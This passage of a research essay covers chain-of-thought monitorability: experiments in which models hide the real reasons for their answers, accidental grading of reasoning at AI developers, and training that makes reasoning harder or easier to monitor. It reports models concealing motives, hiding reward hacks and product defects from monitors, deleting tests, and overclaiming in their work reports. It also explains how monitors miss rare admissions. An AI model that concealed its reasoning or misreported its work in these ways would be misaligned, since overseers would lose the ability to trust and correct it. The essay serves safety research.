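Asking the model directly tests its honesty better than searching its reasoning for an admission, because a question calls on the model to explain itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out an item it almost always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The sentence gave a reason that was either hateful (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans) or mild (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). The item was missing from 56% to 93% of the lists, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

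| Model | Disclosed the hateful reason | Disclosed the mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Models commonly gave a substitute reason, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The most telling comparison is within Qwen3-235B, where each reason made the model drop the item about 92% of the time, but the model disclosed the mild one four times as often. If its reasoning were merely incomplete, we wouldn't expect such a large difference between two equally strong influences in the same place. The difference looks more like concealment, though a mild reason is also easier to guess, and developers train models not to produce hateful text of any kind.

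The experiment has other weaknesses. The reasons were not the models' own, and a model might treat a hateful outburst in its reasoning as an error rather than a motive. At least one reply described the inserted passage, so the passage was apparently still available to the model then, but it may not always have been. The number of follow-up questions also suggests that Hao and colleagues asked about the supposedly missing item even when the model had included it. Excluding those cases could raise DeepSeek-R1's disclosure of the mild reason from 35% to as much as 63%, but its disclosure of the hateful reason would still be only about 7%. In Qwen3-8B, the activations during these explanations matched a pattern for sycophancy more closely than one for dishonesty, so the model may have been producing what a user would like to hear.

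A false reason given in reply to a question is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a gap in the reasoning. Models don't always give false reasons when asked. For example, o3 told METR that its plan went against the user's intention. The informative follow-up to the 2025 OpenAI result would be to ask the model about its exploits before and after the penalty. If it still admitted them afterward, training would have removed a habit of writing them down, whereas new denials would mean that its answers had become dishonest too. A confession would be a better test than an ordinary reply, because training may have rewarded ordinary replies for sounding good.

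The pattern of omissions is weaker evidence, because a penalty on admissions would remove them and leave other idle remarks in place whether or not the model represented a reader. Concealment would be better supported if the admissions returned when the model had good reason to believe that nobody would read or penalize them. Deliberate silence also takes some skill. When Anthropic told models never to reveal a password, even in their reasoning, and had an investigator question them, none kept the secret particularly well over long conversations. That makes it less likely that a model is staying silent on purpose across thousands of chains of thought, although training could teach it to stay silent about one subject without giving it a general ability to keep secrets.

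Researchers could use activations to settle individual cases if they tested what the representations do. Anthropic did not test whether the unwritten thoughts about a grader affected what Mythos Preview wrote. Researchers could weaken the representation of the grader and rerun the task in which the model deleted a test. If the model still deleted the file but mentioned the deletion in its final report, the grader would have been the reason it left the deletion out the first time.

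## What accidental grading of reasoning showed

Most experiments on obfuscation deliberately put strong pressure on a model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally put weak pressure on the reasoning of their own commercial models. At both companies, the programs or models that assigned rewards had access to chains of thought that the developers had meant to keep from them. Neither company had instructed these graders to punish admissions, but a grader with access to a plan to cheat may well lower the score. The incidents therefore amount to unplanned tests of disclosure, under pressure that was milder than a deliberate penalty and closer to how developers train models in practice.

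### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic described the larger of its errors in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical fault gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The fault also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The report gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research applies it to all three models.

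An earlier error in training Opus 4.6 was much smaller. According to the model's system card, Anthropic had exposed reasoning to the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. These episodes occurred disproportionately late in training, and in every one a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says an effect on behaviour is plausible even at that scale, because the episodes came so late. It adds that Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

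Commenters on the forum version, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, disagreed about how much pressure the 8% represents. One argued that there was probably none, since the reward in such tasks depends on whether the model completed the task and not on what it thought along the way. Another replied that graders often work from a list of desired conduct and would naturally penalize a stated intention to misbehave, and that even a grader looking only for task completion might mark down a stated plan to cheat.

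Each may be right about some of the graders. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. But Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score a response by how good it seems. These could easily react to an admission. So the share of episodes in which an admission lowered the model's reward must be below 8%, but nobody has published the figure.

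Anthropic does not know whether the fault changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Two of its tests are relevant, but neither can settle the question. One checks for hidden content in the reasoning. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic retrained the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, once with the original reasoning and once with a paraphrase of it. The two versions did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the original wording held no useful hidden information that the paraphrase removed. The test gave a similar result for Mythos Preview. However, a model that reasoned in plain English but had learned to leave out its admissions would also pass this test.

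The other test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete an assigned secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. Anthropic thinks the fault plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. But Opus 4.6, one of those earlier models, was trained under the same fault, so the fault alone doesn't explain the increase well.

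The error does fairly little damage to Anthropic's own safety argument, which relies on the claim that a model can't do sophisticated step-by-step planning about something without writing about it. This claim doesn't require a model to disclose all its reasoning, and Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model does. Redwood Research likewise expects training on the chain of thought to affect mostly how inclined a model is to write out its reasoning, rather than whether it needs to. The error is more damaging for anyone who wants to treat a clean chain of thought as a sign of honesty.

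The accidental grading is also a reason to be careful with a company's assurances that it has not trained on reasoning. In a February 2026 report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. The larger fault had already affected that model. The April report repeats the sentence with "generally" added.

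Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to catch the problem. Someone who read exactly what the graders saw in 100 random episodes would have had about a 0.02% chance (0.92^100) of missing a fault that affected 8% of episodes. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error. Redwood also proposes an automatic check that changes only the chain of thought in an attempt and looks for a change in the reward. This would measure the pressure on the chain of thought, which is more useful than counting exposed episodes.

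### How OpenAI looked for damage

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought after it built a system to detect such grading and ran it on past training. In May 2026 it reported that the language models used to read and score transcripts had seen reasoning in some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and of several Instant and mini models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts.

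Outsiders had not suspected this. In its post on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping such pressure off its models, citing how openly o3 described its intentions to misbehave. But o3's openness turned out to be weak evidence of how OpenAI had trained its other models.

Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's findings before publication, and OpenAI revised its text to answer the most important questions. The company had two main lines of evidence that little harm was done:

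- **The graders' scores.** OpenAI compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different instructions.
- **The monitorability score.** This stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found the score unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

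OpenAI also cited experiments in which reinforcement learning was not enough to change properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments put more samples under pressure than the accidental grading had for any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading probably had no substantial effects, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed.

### Why a fifth of the concern remained

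The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern about deploying the models that news of the grading would otherwise have added. To use invented numbers, if the news alone had raised the estimated chance of some harm from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it back down to 1.2%. The 80% is a personal judgement, and the reasoning behind it is more useful than the figure. Before OpenAI investigated, it was plausible that the models' chains of thought had strongly affected the graders' scores and that monitorability had dropped sharply. Either effect would have been easy to see, and OpenAI found neither.

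There may still be an effect too small to detect in the graders' scores but large enough to change some part of the chain of thought that the monitorability score doesn't capture. The comparison of graders was fairly coarse. If two graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3% of the time, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the chain of thought could go unnoticed.

A 1% effect on 1.5% of a very large training run is still a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case up to 1.5 billion tokens would have come from attempts where the chain of thought changed the grade. That might be more training than in almost any published study of how fast reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI treats the true size of the run as commercially sensitive.

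The reviewer suggests that a better measurement would be to divide the average difference between the rewards from the two kinds of grader by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the effect of the chain of thought were one ten-thousandth of the total variation, a million attempts would put about as much pressure on the reasoning as 100 attempts rewarded only for their reasoning. This assumes that pressure adds up linearly. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against that assumption, but says the companies' training teams probably know much more about it.

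The reviewer also tentatively estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading taught these models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things. The reviewer thinks this would not directly make the current models much more dangerous. But developers would lose an early warning, and the habit could spread to models later trained on these models' outputs.

OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this kind of suppression was unlikely but could not share their reasons. A reader who trusts them will find it reasonable to think that the accidental grading did little damage. The reviewer says that someone who suspects the company of choosing its evidence to reassure people should not find the argument convincing at all.

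### Fifteen attempts in a million

The reviewer describes a hypothetical case that the evidence doesn't rule out. In 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model's chain of thought mentions a power-seeking goal. The grader lowers the reward for those attempts, but the reasoning doesn't otherwise affect the reward. Over the training run, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal and changes nothing else.

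The penalized attempts would be 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, which is 0.0015%, or 15 in every million. The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. A comparison of the graders' scores could not detect so few. The correction also slightly weakens the reviewer's argument from scale. If the total is ten trillion tokens, as guessed, the penalized attempts would contain about 150 million tokens rather than 1.5 billion. That is still a considerable amount of training on one narrow subject.

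The rarer an admission is, the more transcripts someone must read to find one, but the fewer chances training has to penalize it. The following figures assume that each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, so ten trillion tokens make a billion attempts, and that the grader penalizes every admission it sees.

| Frequency of the admission | Penalized attempts in the run | Attempts to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
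|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 150 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 | 3,000,000 |

An admission as common as the one in the hypothetical case would be easy to find, at least in transcripts from before the model learned to suppress it. The reviewer accepts that OpenAI's staff, or models that search transcripts for anomalies, may have read enough transcripts to rule out an admission that common. Fifteen penalties in a billion attempts would probably teach the model nothing. The danger is greatest between these extremes, when an admission is common enough for training to affect it but so rare that everyone overlooked it.

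This argument assumes that models learn about each kind of admission separately, which may not be true. If graders regularly lowered the reward for more ordinary admissions, such as a plan to skip a tedious check, the model might learn to keep unflattering thoughts out of its reasoning in general, including a worrying goal that no grader had penalized. The table can't rule this out, although such a broad habit should be easier to detect by other means.

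The reviewer makes a similar point about a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but, 1% of the time, changes its score by one point out of ten because of it. If such diffuse pressure did dangerous damage, the damage would probably also show up in the monitorability score, though a narrow effect on one rare subject might not.

### What the monitorability score can register

Redwood's reviewer found no major fault in how OpenAI measures monitorability, but the score averages over behaviours that a test can produce often enough to count. In its basic form, the score is the share of attempts with some behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of attempts without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. Suppose that it flagged one in every hundred attempts with the behaviour only because the model made a rare admission, and that training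 removes all those admissions. The monitor then flags 79%, and the score falls to 0.711, a change researchers could easily mistake for noise. If no test gives the model occasion to mention the goal it would have admitted, the score doesn't change at all.

OpenAI also withholds results when it has too few cases to measure, following rules described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some of its tests, like the hint studies, compare how often a behaviour occurs with and without an added element in the problem. The researchers do not report a result from these tests if fewer than 10% of the problems show an increase. For other tests, they require at least three attempts that show the behaviour. If a behaviour occurred once in a thousand attempts, they would need about 3,000 attempts to expect three cases.

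These rules have a good statistical purpose. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), monitorability seemed to drop late in a large training run. The model had in fact mostly stopped sandbagging. Many of the remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the monitor appeared to fail when there was no bad intention in the chain of thought for it to find. Guan and colleagues changed the procedure. They draw 30 answers to each problem with the added element and 30 without, use 60% of them to decide whether the difference is real, and calculate the score from the rest. From about step 600 onward, too few problems passed this check, and the apparent drop disappeared.

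The new procedure avoids a false alarm, but once misconduct has become rare, the score does not show whether the model still admits the few cases that occur. That may be acceptable for everyday reward hacking, which is common enough to measure. Admissions of a worrying motive are the most likely to be too rare to measure.

OpenAI's measurements can detect a broad decline in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better able to control its own chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Whatever caused that change, OpenAI looked for the same kind of change in GPT-5.4 and did not find it.

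### How much pressure disclosure withstood

The accidental grading did not visibly erase disclosure at OpenAI, which is modest evidence that disclosure is robust. If any contact with a grader removed admissions, a grader that read 1.5% of the attempts in a run might have caused a measurable loss. Anthropic's larger exposure adds little evidence either way, because the company reported no comparable check of its effects and the reasoning may have been irrelevant to what many of its graders scored.

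It is harder to say that the models' honesty held up. The graders probably reacted only slightly to the reasoning, so the models may have kept disclosing because they had almost no incentive to stop. A steady score during the affected stages also doesn't rule out an earlier loss of openness. Anthropic starts training each new model on transcripts from earlier ones, and it traces that line back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research says OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs.

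Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that something like this has happened at Anthropic. He guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training, but that the accidental grading is not the main cause. He puts more weight on spillover, in which training that scores only the final output also changes the chain of thought. Redwood's review of the OpenAI case likewise warns against focusing on accidental grading when other pressures may matter more.

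More targeted experiments could narrow the uncertainty. Training may change different properties of the reasoning at very different speeds, so the reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat its deliberate experiments with a property closer to the real worry, such as whether a model occasionally mentions misaligned tendencies. Researchers could give a model a harmless but unusual goal that it mentions once in a thousand attempts, have a grader penalize the mention in 1.5% of training, and count how many mentions remain at the end.

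## How openness is lost without a penalty, and how far it can be restored

Keeping chains of thought away from graders only partly protects disclosure. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that spillover has affected Claude models more than accidental grading has, which is hard to check from outside Anthropic. But experiments on open models show that disclosure can fade even when nobody punishes it, often as a side effect of a developer's harmless goal, such as better or cheaper answers.

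### Spillover from rewards on the answer

Spillover occurs because largely the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, and because training adjusts the model on the whole text, including reasoning the grader was not shown.

In an example with invented numbers, a grader reads only the answers and subtracts 0.45 from the reward when an answer admits an exploit. The model admits the exploit in 60% of answers when its chain of thought is open about it and in 20% when its chain of thought is silent about it. Open chains lose 0.27 on average and silent chains lose 0.09, so training favors silent chains by 0.18 even though the grader never reads the chains. The difference would disappear if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning, but then a monitor couldn't learn anything about the answer from the reasoning.

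*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training can obfuscate a model's reasoning even when the grader sees only the output. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and colleagues in which obfuscation from such training carried over to tasks outside the training. Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to train only on final outputs therefore removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but some remains, and how much depends on whether the grader reacts to admissions in the answer.

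### Training for shorter reasoning

Long chains of thought take time and cost money, so developers also reward brevity. Anwar and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They rewarded correct answers. When every attempt at a question was correct, they also penalized the attempts longer than the median. After 200 training steps, the median length of the model's chain of thought on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 681 tokens to 230.

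A second model rated each chain from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer) and on legibility (whether a person could follow it unaided). The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings. The average score fell only 8%, from 3.79 to 3.48, although the chains lost two-thirds of their words. Much of what disappeared was probably repetition. Accuracy fell too, from 50.4% to 44.3% on the science questions and from 77.9% to 58.8% on competition mathematics. Anwar and colleagues call the effect on performance slight, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in mathematics.

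The model had nothing to confess in any of these problems, so the experiment measured a loss of explanation rather than a loss of honesty. But a reward for brevity discourages any text the model doesn't need to complete the task, and that usually includes an admission of reward hacking.

### Learning about monitors from documents

A model can also learn about an incentive by reading about it. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, whose experiment Anwar and colleagues repeated, first used invented documents to teach GPT-OSS-120B to conceal product defects from customers. They then used more documents to describe a monitor that read chains of thought and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, and the researchers never rewarded or penalized the chain of thought. Even so, the model's reasoning became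 less explicit about the strategy while it continued to deny the defects.

In the repeated experiment, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the conversations that involved one, compared with 0.7% before the training. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 39.5% of the denials. The change in the reasoning is more informative than the denials, which the first documents taught. The later documents added only a reader and a threat, so the change looks more like concealment in the ordinary sense than anything training for brevity produces.

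### How much control models have over their reasoning

To deliberately conceal something in its chain of thought, a model has to control what it writes there. Controllability is how well it can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. Researchers measure it by giving the model problems along with instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lowercase letters, and counting how many chains of thought comply.

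OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results in March 2026 from tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on controlling their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that OpenAI may not have counted as current. The models were much better at controlling their final answers, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. In one test, GPT-5.2 was supposed to avoid the term "XOR". It wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the term, then used it four more times.

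OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought. Longer reasoning reduced that control, and in one small open model, reinforcement learning cut it by more than a factor of ten. These two effects gave some hope that further training would keep control low. But OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew why it was low, and began publishing the control score for new models as an early warning.

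The score rose sharply within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 60.9% for Astra, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for question-answering tasks and chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, so they are comparable with one another but not directly with the March range. The increase appeared across all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. When a user told the models to alternate capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem, both GPT-5.5 and Astra solved it, but GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to comply and never did, while Astra complied from the first letter.

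Astra also departs from the earlier finding about reinforcement learning, because its control over its reasoning increased during that training. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the difference. It was still investigating the cause when it released the model, but had found that control rose along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

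### Whether more control means less disclosure

A model that can control its reasoning is not necessarily deceiving anyone. The tests measure whether a model follows instructions that are mostly about style, and a model that writes in alternating capitals on request hides nothing by doing so. The evidence is mixed on whether models with more control also tend to disclose less.

Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, deliberately made models' reasoning easier to control. They trained open models on mathematical reasoning in a variety of voices, with no examples of evading a monitor, and the models became better at following quite different instructions about their reasoning. The researchers then gave the models a covert side task alongside a main one. The smaller model's monitorability, on the score that OpenAI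 uses, fell from 0.94 to 0.68 even without an instruction to hide anything. When the model was told to hide the side task, the score fell to 0.22.

Shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the loss, because on the side tasks the gap remained between chains of similar length. On physics side tasks that the model could solve without written reasoning, monitorability was 0.16 lower than before the training, compared with only 0.07 lower on those that required it. The training therefore seems to have mainly weakened the model's tendency to disclose. But these side tasks were assigned, and a model may treat leaving them out of its reasoning differently from leaving out its own misconduct.

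A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), gives some contrary evidence. It treats controllability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, models with more control over their chain of thought were no better at evading a monitor in some tests. Greater control is therefore a reason to test disclosure directly, but measuring control is a poor substitute for that test.

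### What changed in Astra

OpenAI tested Astra's disclosure directly, including in tests that did not push the model to hide anything. Astra's chains of thought were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap came from shorter chains that omitted or weakened the evidence, and more of Astra's chains were empty or nearly empty. OpenAI attributes this to Astra having less need to write out its reasoning and a lower tendency to do so. Most of the gap disappeared among longer chains of equal length.

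The gap did not close in two of the tests. In these, an element the researchers had added to the problem changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to that element. When Astra got around a constraint in coding tasks, it often presented the workaround as a normal way to organize code, while Sol more explicitly described its own as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's milder wording consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, though not necessarily deliberate. Such a euphemism is more troubling evidence about honesty than a gap, because describing a hack as ordinary practice comes close to making a false statement.

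Some disclosure moved from the reasoning to the final answer. In two tests, Astra's final answers cited the added element more often than Sol's did, and in one of those tests Astra's reasoning had become less revealing. Users read the answer, so Astra became more open with them in that respect, even as it became harder to monitor. But not all of its better scores on visible behaviour reflect openness. In one test of covert side tasks, its actions revealed the violation more often only because it was worse at hiding it.

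OpenAI released Astra partly because its conduct seemed better. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. Fewer flags could mean less misconduct or less evidence of it. Serious violations such as deleting data without permission are visible in the actions themselves, so better conduct probably explains most of the drop. That inference is weaker for subtler failures such as deliberately poor work, which OpenAI acknowledges is hard to distinguish from honest mistakes without the reasoning.

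*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a forum post, accuses OpenAI of playing down how much monitorability it has lost. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI also found that the two GPT-6.2 models more often omitted known obstacles when reporting on their work, so they disclosed less to users, who may never see the reasoning. Mowshowitz sees no sign of a plan to fix the monitoring problem. In September, OpenAI had listed several lines of research, including training that encourages monitorability, but said there was real uncertainty about whether they would succeed.

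### Causes that developers won't want to remove

OpenAI's November study looked for causes at each stage of making a model. It used two proxies, controllability and the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. A model that predicts text better after its initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

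Better prediction is the basic aim of initial training, and developers are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning readable. The effect of model-generated text is easier to avoid, at least in principle. That effect also makes it more plausible that a habit one model acquires will reach its successors, as Redwood Research feared after the accidental grading.

Developers can restore some openness by using more computation. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI work in which a relatively small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful one with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A company that serves millions of requests has a commercial reason to choose the more powerful model with short reasoning, so disclosure can decline without anyone intending to conceal anything.

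### Asking for openness

Telling a model to disclose sometimes restores openness, because the control that lets it leave information out of its reasoning also lets it include that information. Yong and colleagues told their more controllable models to state in their reasoning any hidden objective or outside influence on the answer. On one set of questions this restored monitorability to about the original model's level, and on another it raised it above that level. The instruction helped little where monitorability was already high, and on one set it made monitorability slightly worse.

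*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, found that follow-up questions can help too. But both techniques rely on the model's willingness to cooperate. An employee who explains herself whenever her manager asks is more honest than one who refuses, but her openness still depends partly on being asked, which it wouldn't if she had a stable disposition to be open.

### A reward for informative reasoning

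Anwar and colleagues try to restore disclosure through training. One approach would be to reward the model when a monitor judges its conduct correctly, but they note that similar earlier work brought only limited and inconsistent gains. The approach also requires labels for misconduct, and developers can't label misconduct they haven't anticipated.

One method rewards mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. This measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt reveals. If the model writes the same paragraph before every output, the mutual information is zero.

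To estimate it, they have the model make *n* attempts at each prompt *x*. Attempt *i* consists of a chain of thought *z*ᵢ and an output *o*ᵢ, and its reward is:

*r*ᵢ = (1 / |*o*ᵢ|) × [ log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log( (1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ]

- *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the output after the chain of thought that actually preceded it.
- (1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) is the average probability of the same output after each of the *n* chains for that prompt. It estimates how likely the output would seem to someone who knew the prompt but not which chain came first.
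- The difference between the two logarithms is positive when the output's own chain makes it more likely than a typical chain does.
- |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. Dividing by it puts short and long outputs on a similar scale.

Suppose one of four attempts is a hack. The hack has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others, so the average is 0.3. The reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the hack were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero. Reasoning that distinguishes a hack from honest work therefore gets a higher reward than reasoning that could precede either, and nobody has to identify the hack.

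The method also treats all rewards above the 75th percentile of a group as equal. This focuses training on the least informative chains, since making an already clear chain clearer earns no extra reward. When the researchers rewarded the plain average instead, monitorability was lower in every comparison.

### The limit on changes in behaviour

The reward alone does not guarantee reasoning that people can understand. It is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a chain of thought could make the output easy for the model to predict and still mislead a human reader. Training could also raise the reward by changing the model's behaviour in arbitrary ways.

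Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model can change what it produces after a given chain of thought. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each possible output's probability, divides it by the original probability, and sums the results. If the starting model writes each of two programs with probability 0.5 after some chain, a shift to 0.75 and 0.25 gives a divergence of 0.25, and a shift to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.64. The main coding experiment set the limit at 0.4.

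The limit discourages the model from giving old words new meanings, but the model can still change its behavior by writing different reasoning in its chain of thought.

### Results on code

The coding experiment began with a model that already obfuscated. The researchers had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to pass visible tests while avoiding detection by a monitor. They had three such models and chose the one that cheated most. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set. The repair did not reward correct code or use feedback from a monitor. They then tested the models on 192 new problems, with four attempts at each.

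| | Before repair | Repair with the limit | Repair without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Hacks the monitor detected | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

With the limit, undetected hacks fell from 654 of the 768 attempts to about 130. The reduction in hacking contributed more to this than better detection did. Alone, it would have left about 200 undetected hacks, while better detection alone would have left about 415. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks, so the repaired model was far from transparent.

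The version without the limit had fewer undetected hacks, about 38 per run, but mostly because more of its programs failed without cheating. Roughly 69% of its programs were neither hacks nor correct, compared with 25% with the limit. About three-quarters of the monitor's alarms were also false without the limit, compared with fewer than a quarter with it.

The results are sensitive to the size of the limit. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 0.4, false alarms averaged 14.9% and correct programs 30.4%, with wide variation between runs. The researchers chose 0.4 from measurements during training, before they saw the results on new problems. A developer using the method on another model would probably have to search for a suitable value again.

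The method also recovered some of the explanation the model had lost through training for brevity. On the science questions, it restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

### Revelation and replacement

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways their training can make a model easier to monitor. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In replacement, both its reasoning and its behavior change. The reward doesn't inherently favor either.

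Most of the improvement in the coding experiment came from the repaired model producing good reasoning more often. The original obfuscating model solved 12.0% of the problems after its own chains of thought, but 47.6% when the researchers gave it the repaired model's chains, so it could already turn good reasoning into correct code. The repaired model solved only 10.8% when it had to continue from the original model's chains.

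The model also seems to have become more open about its hacks. The monitor caught 9 hacks before the repair and about 74 per run afterwards, although there were far fewer hacks in total. If well-hidden hacks had simply disappeared, the detection rate could have risen, but not the number detected.

The evidence of revelation is weaker for the model that concealed product defects. With the limit in place, the repair reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% and raised the monitor's detection rate from 39.5% to 93.1%. Anwar and colleagues call the higher detection rate consistent with revelation. But the monitor caught denials in about 22% of the conversations involving a defect before the repair and about 23% afterwards, while undetected denials fell from about 34% to 2%. The model may have replaced its hidden denials with disclosures and left the visible ones much as they were.

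Disclosure to customers rose from 17.3% to 74.6%, still below the 98.8% before any of the training. Without the limit that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, the model disclosed the defect every time. That limit protected useful skills in the coding experiment, but here it probably preserved some of the dishonesty.

In a test on harmful requests, the training came closer to making the reasoning more revealing without changing the model's behavior. On one of three sets of requests, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 21.9% before the training to 22.8% after. But a monitor reading the partial reasoning became better at predicting which responses would be unsafe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 61.3% to 66.1%.

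Revelation means that a model's openness can change while its conduct stays the same. This is useful for oversight, but it also suggests that the model's openness depends more on recent training than on any settled tendency to disclose. Replacement improves the conduct itself, but it is weaker evidence of openness, because a model that cheats less has less to admit and may still stay silent about the cheating that remains.

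The repairs show that obfuscation need not be permanent. Training had made honest reports and honest work rare in these models but had not destroyed their ability to produce them. A stable disposition to honesty would also have to last when disclosure again reduced the model's reward, and Anwar and colleagues leave robustness under further training and renewed monitor pressure to future work. There is reason to expect obfuscation to return, because the repair changes what the model tends to write but not the rewards that led it to leave exploits unmentioned. If training on those rewards resumed, an undisclosed exploit would again receive more reward than an honest attempt.

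## Rewarding a model for reporting its own misconduct

Confession training prompts a model to admit any misconduct and rewards honest reports, like the one on the chef's letter, whereas mutual-information repair only rewards informative reasoning. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced confession training in a December 2025 paper, "Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions", and tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

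### What models report without the training

Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, usually finish by telling the user what they did. These reports are often misleading. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review a set of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

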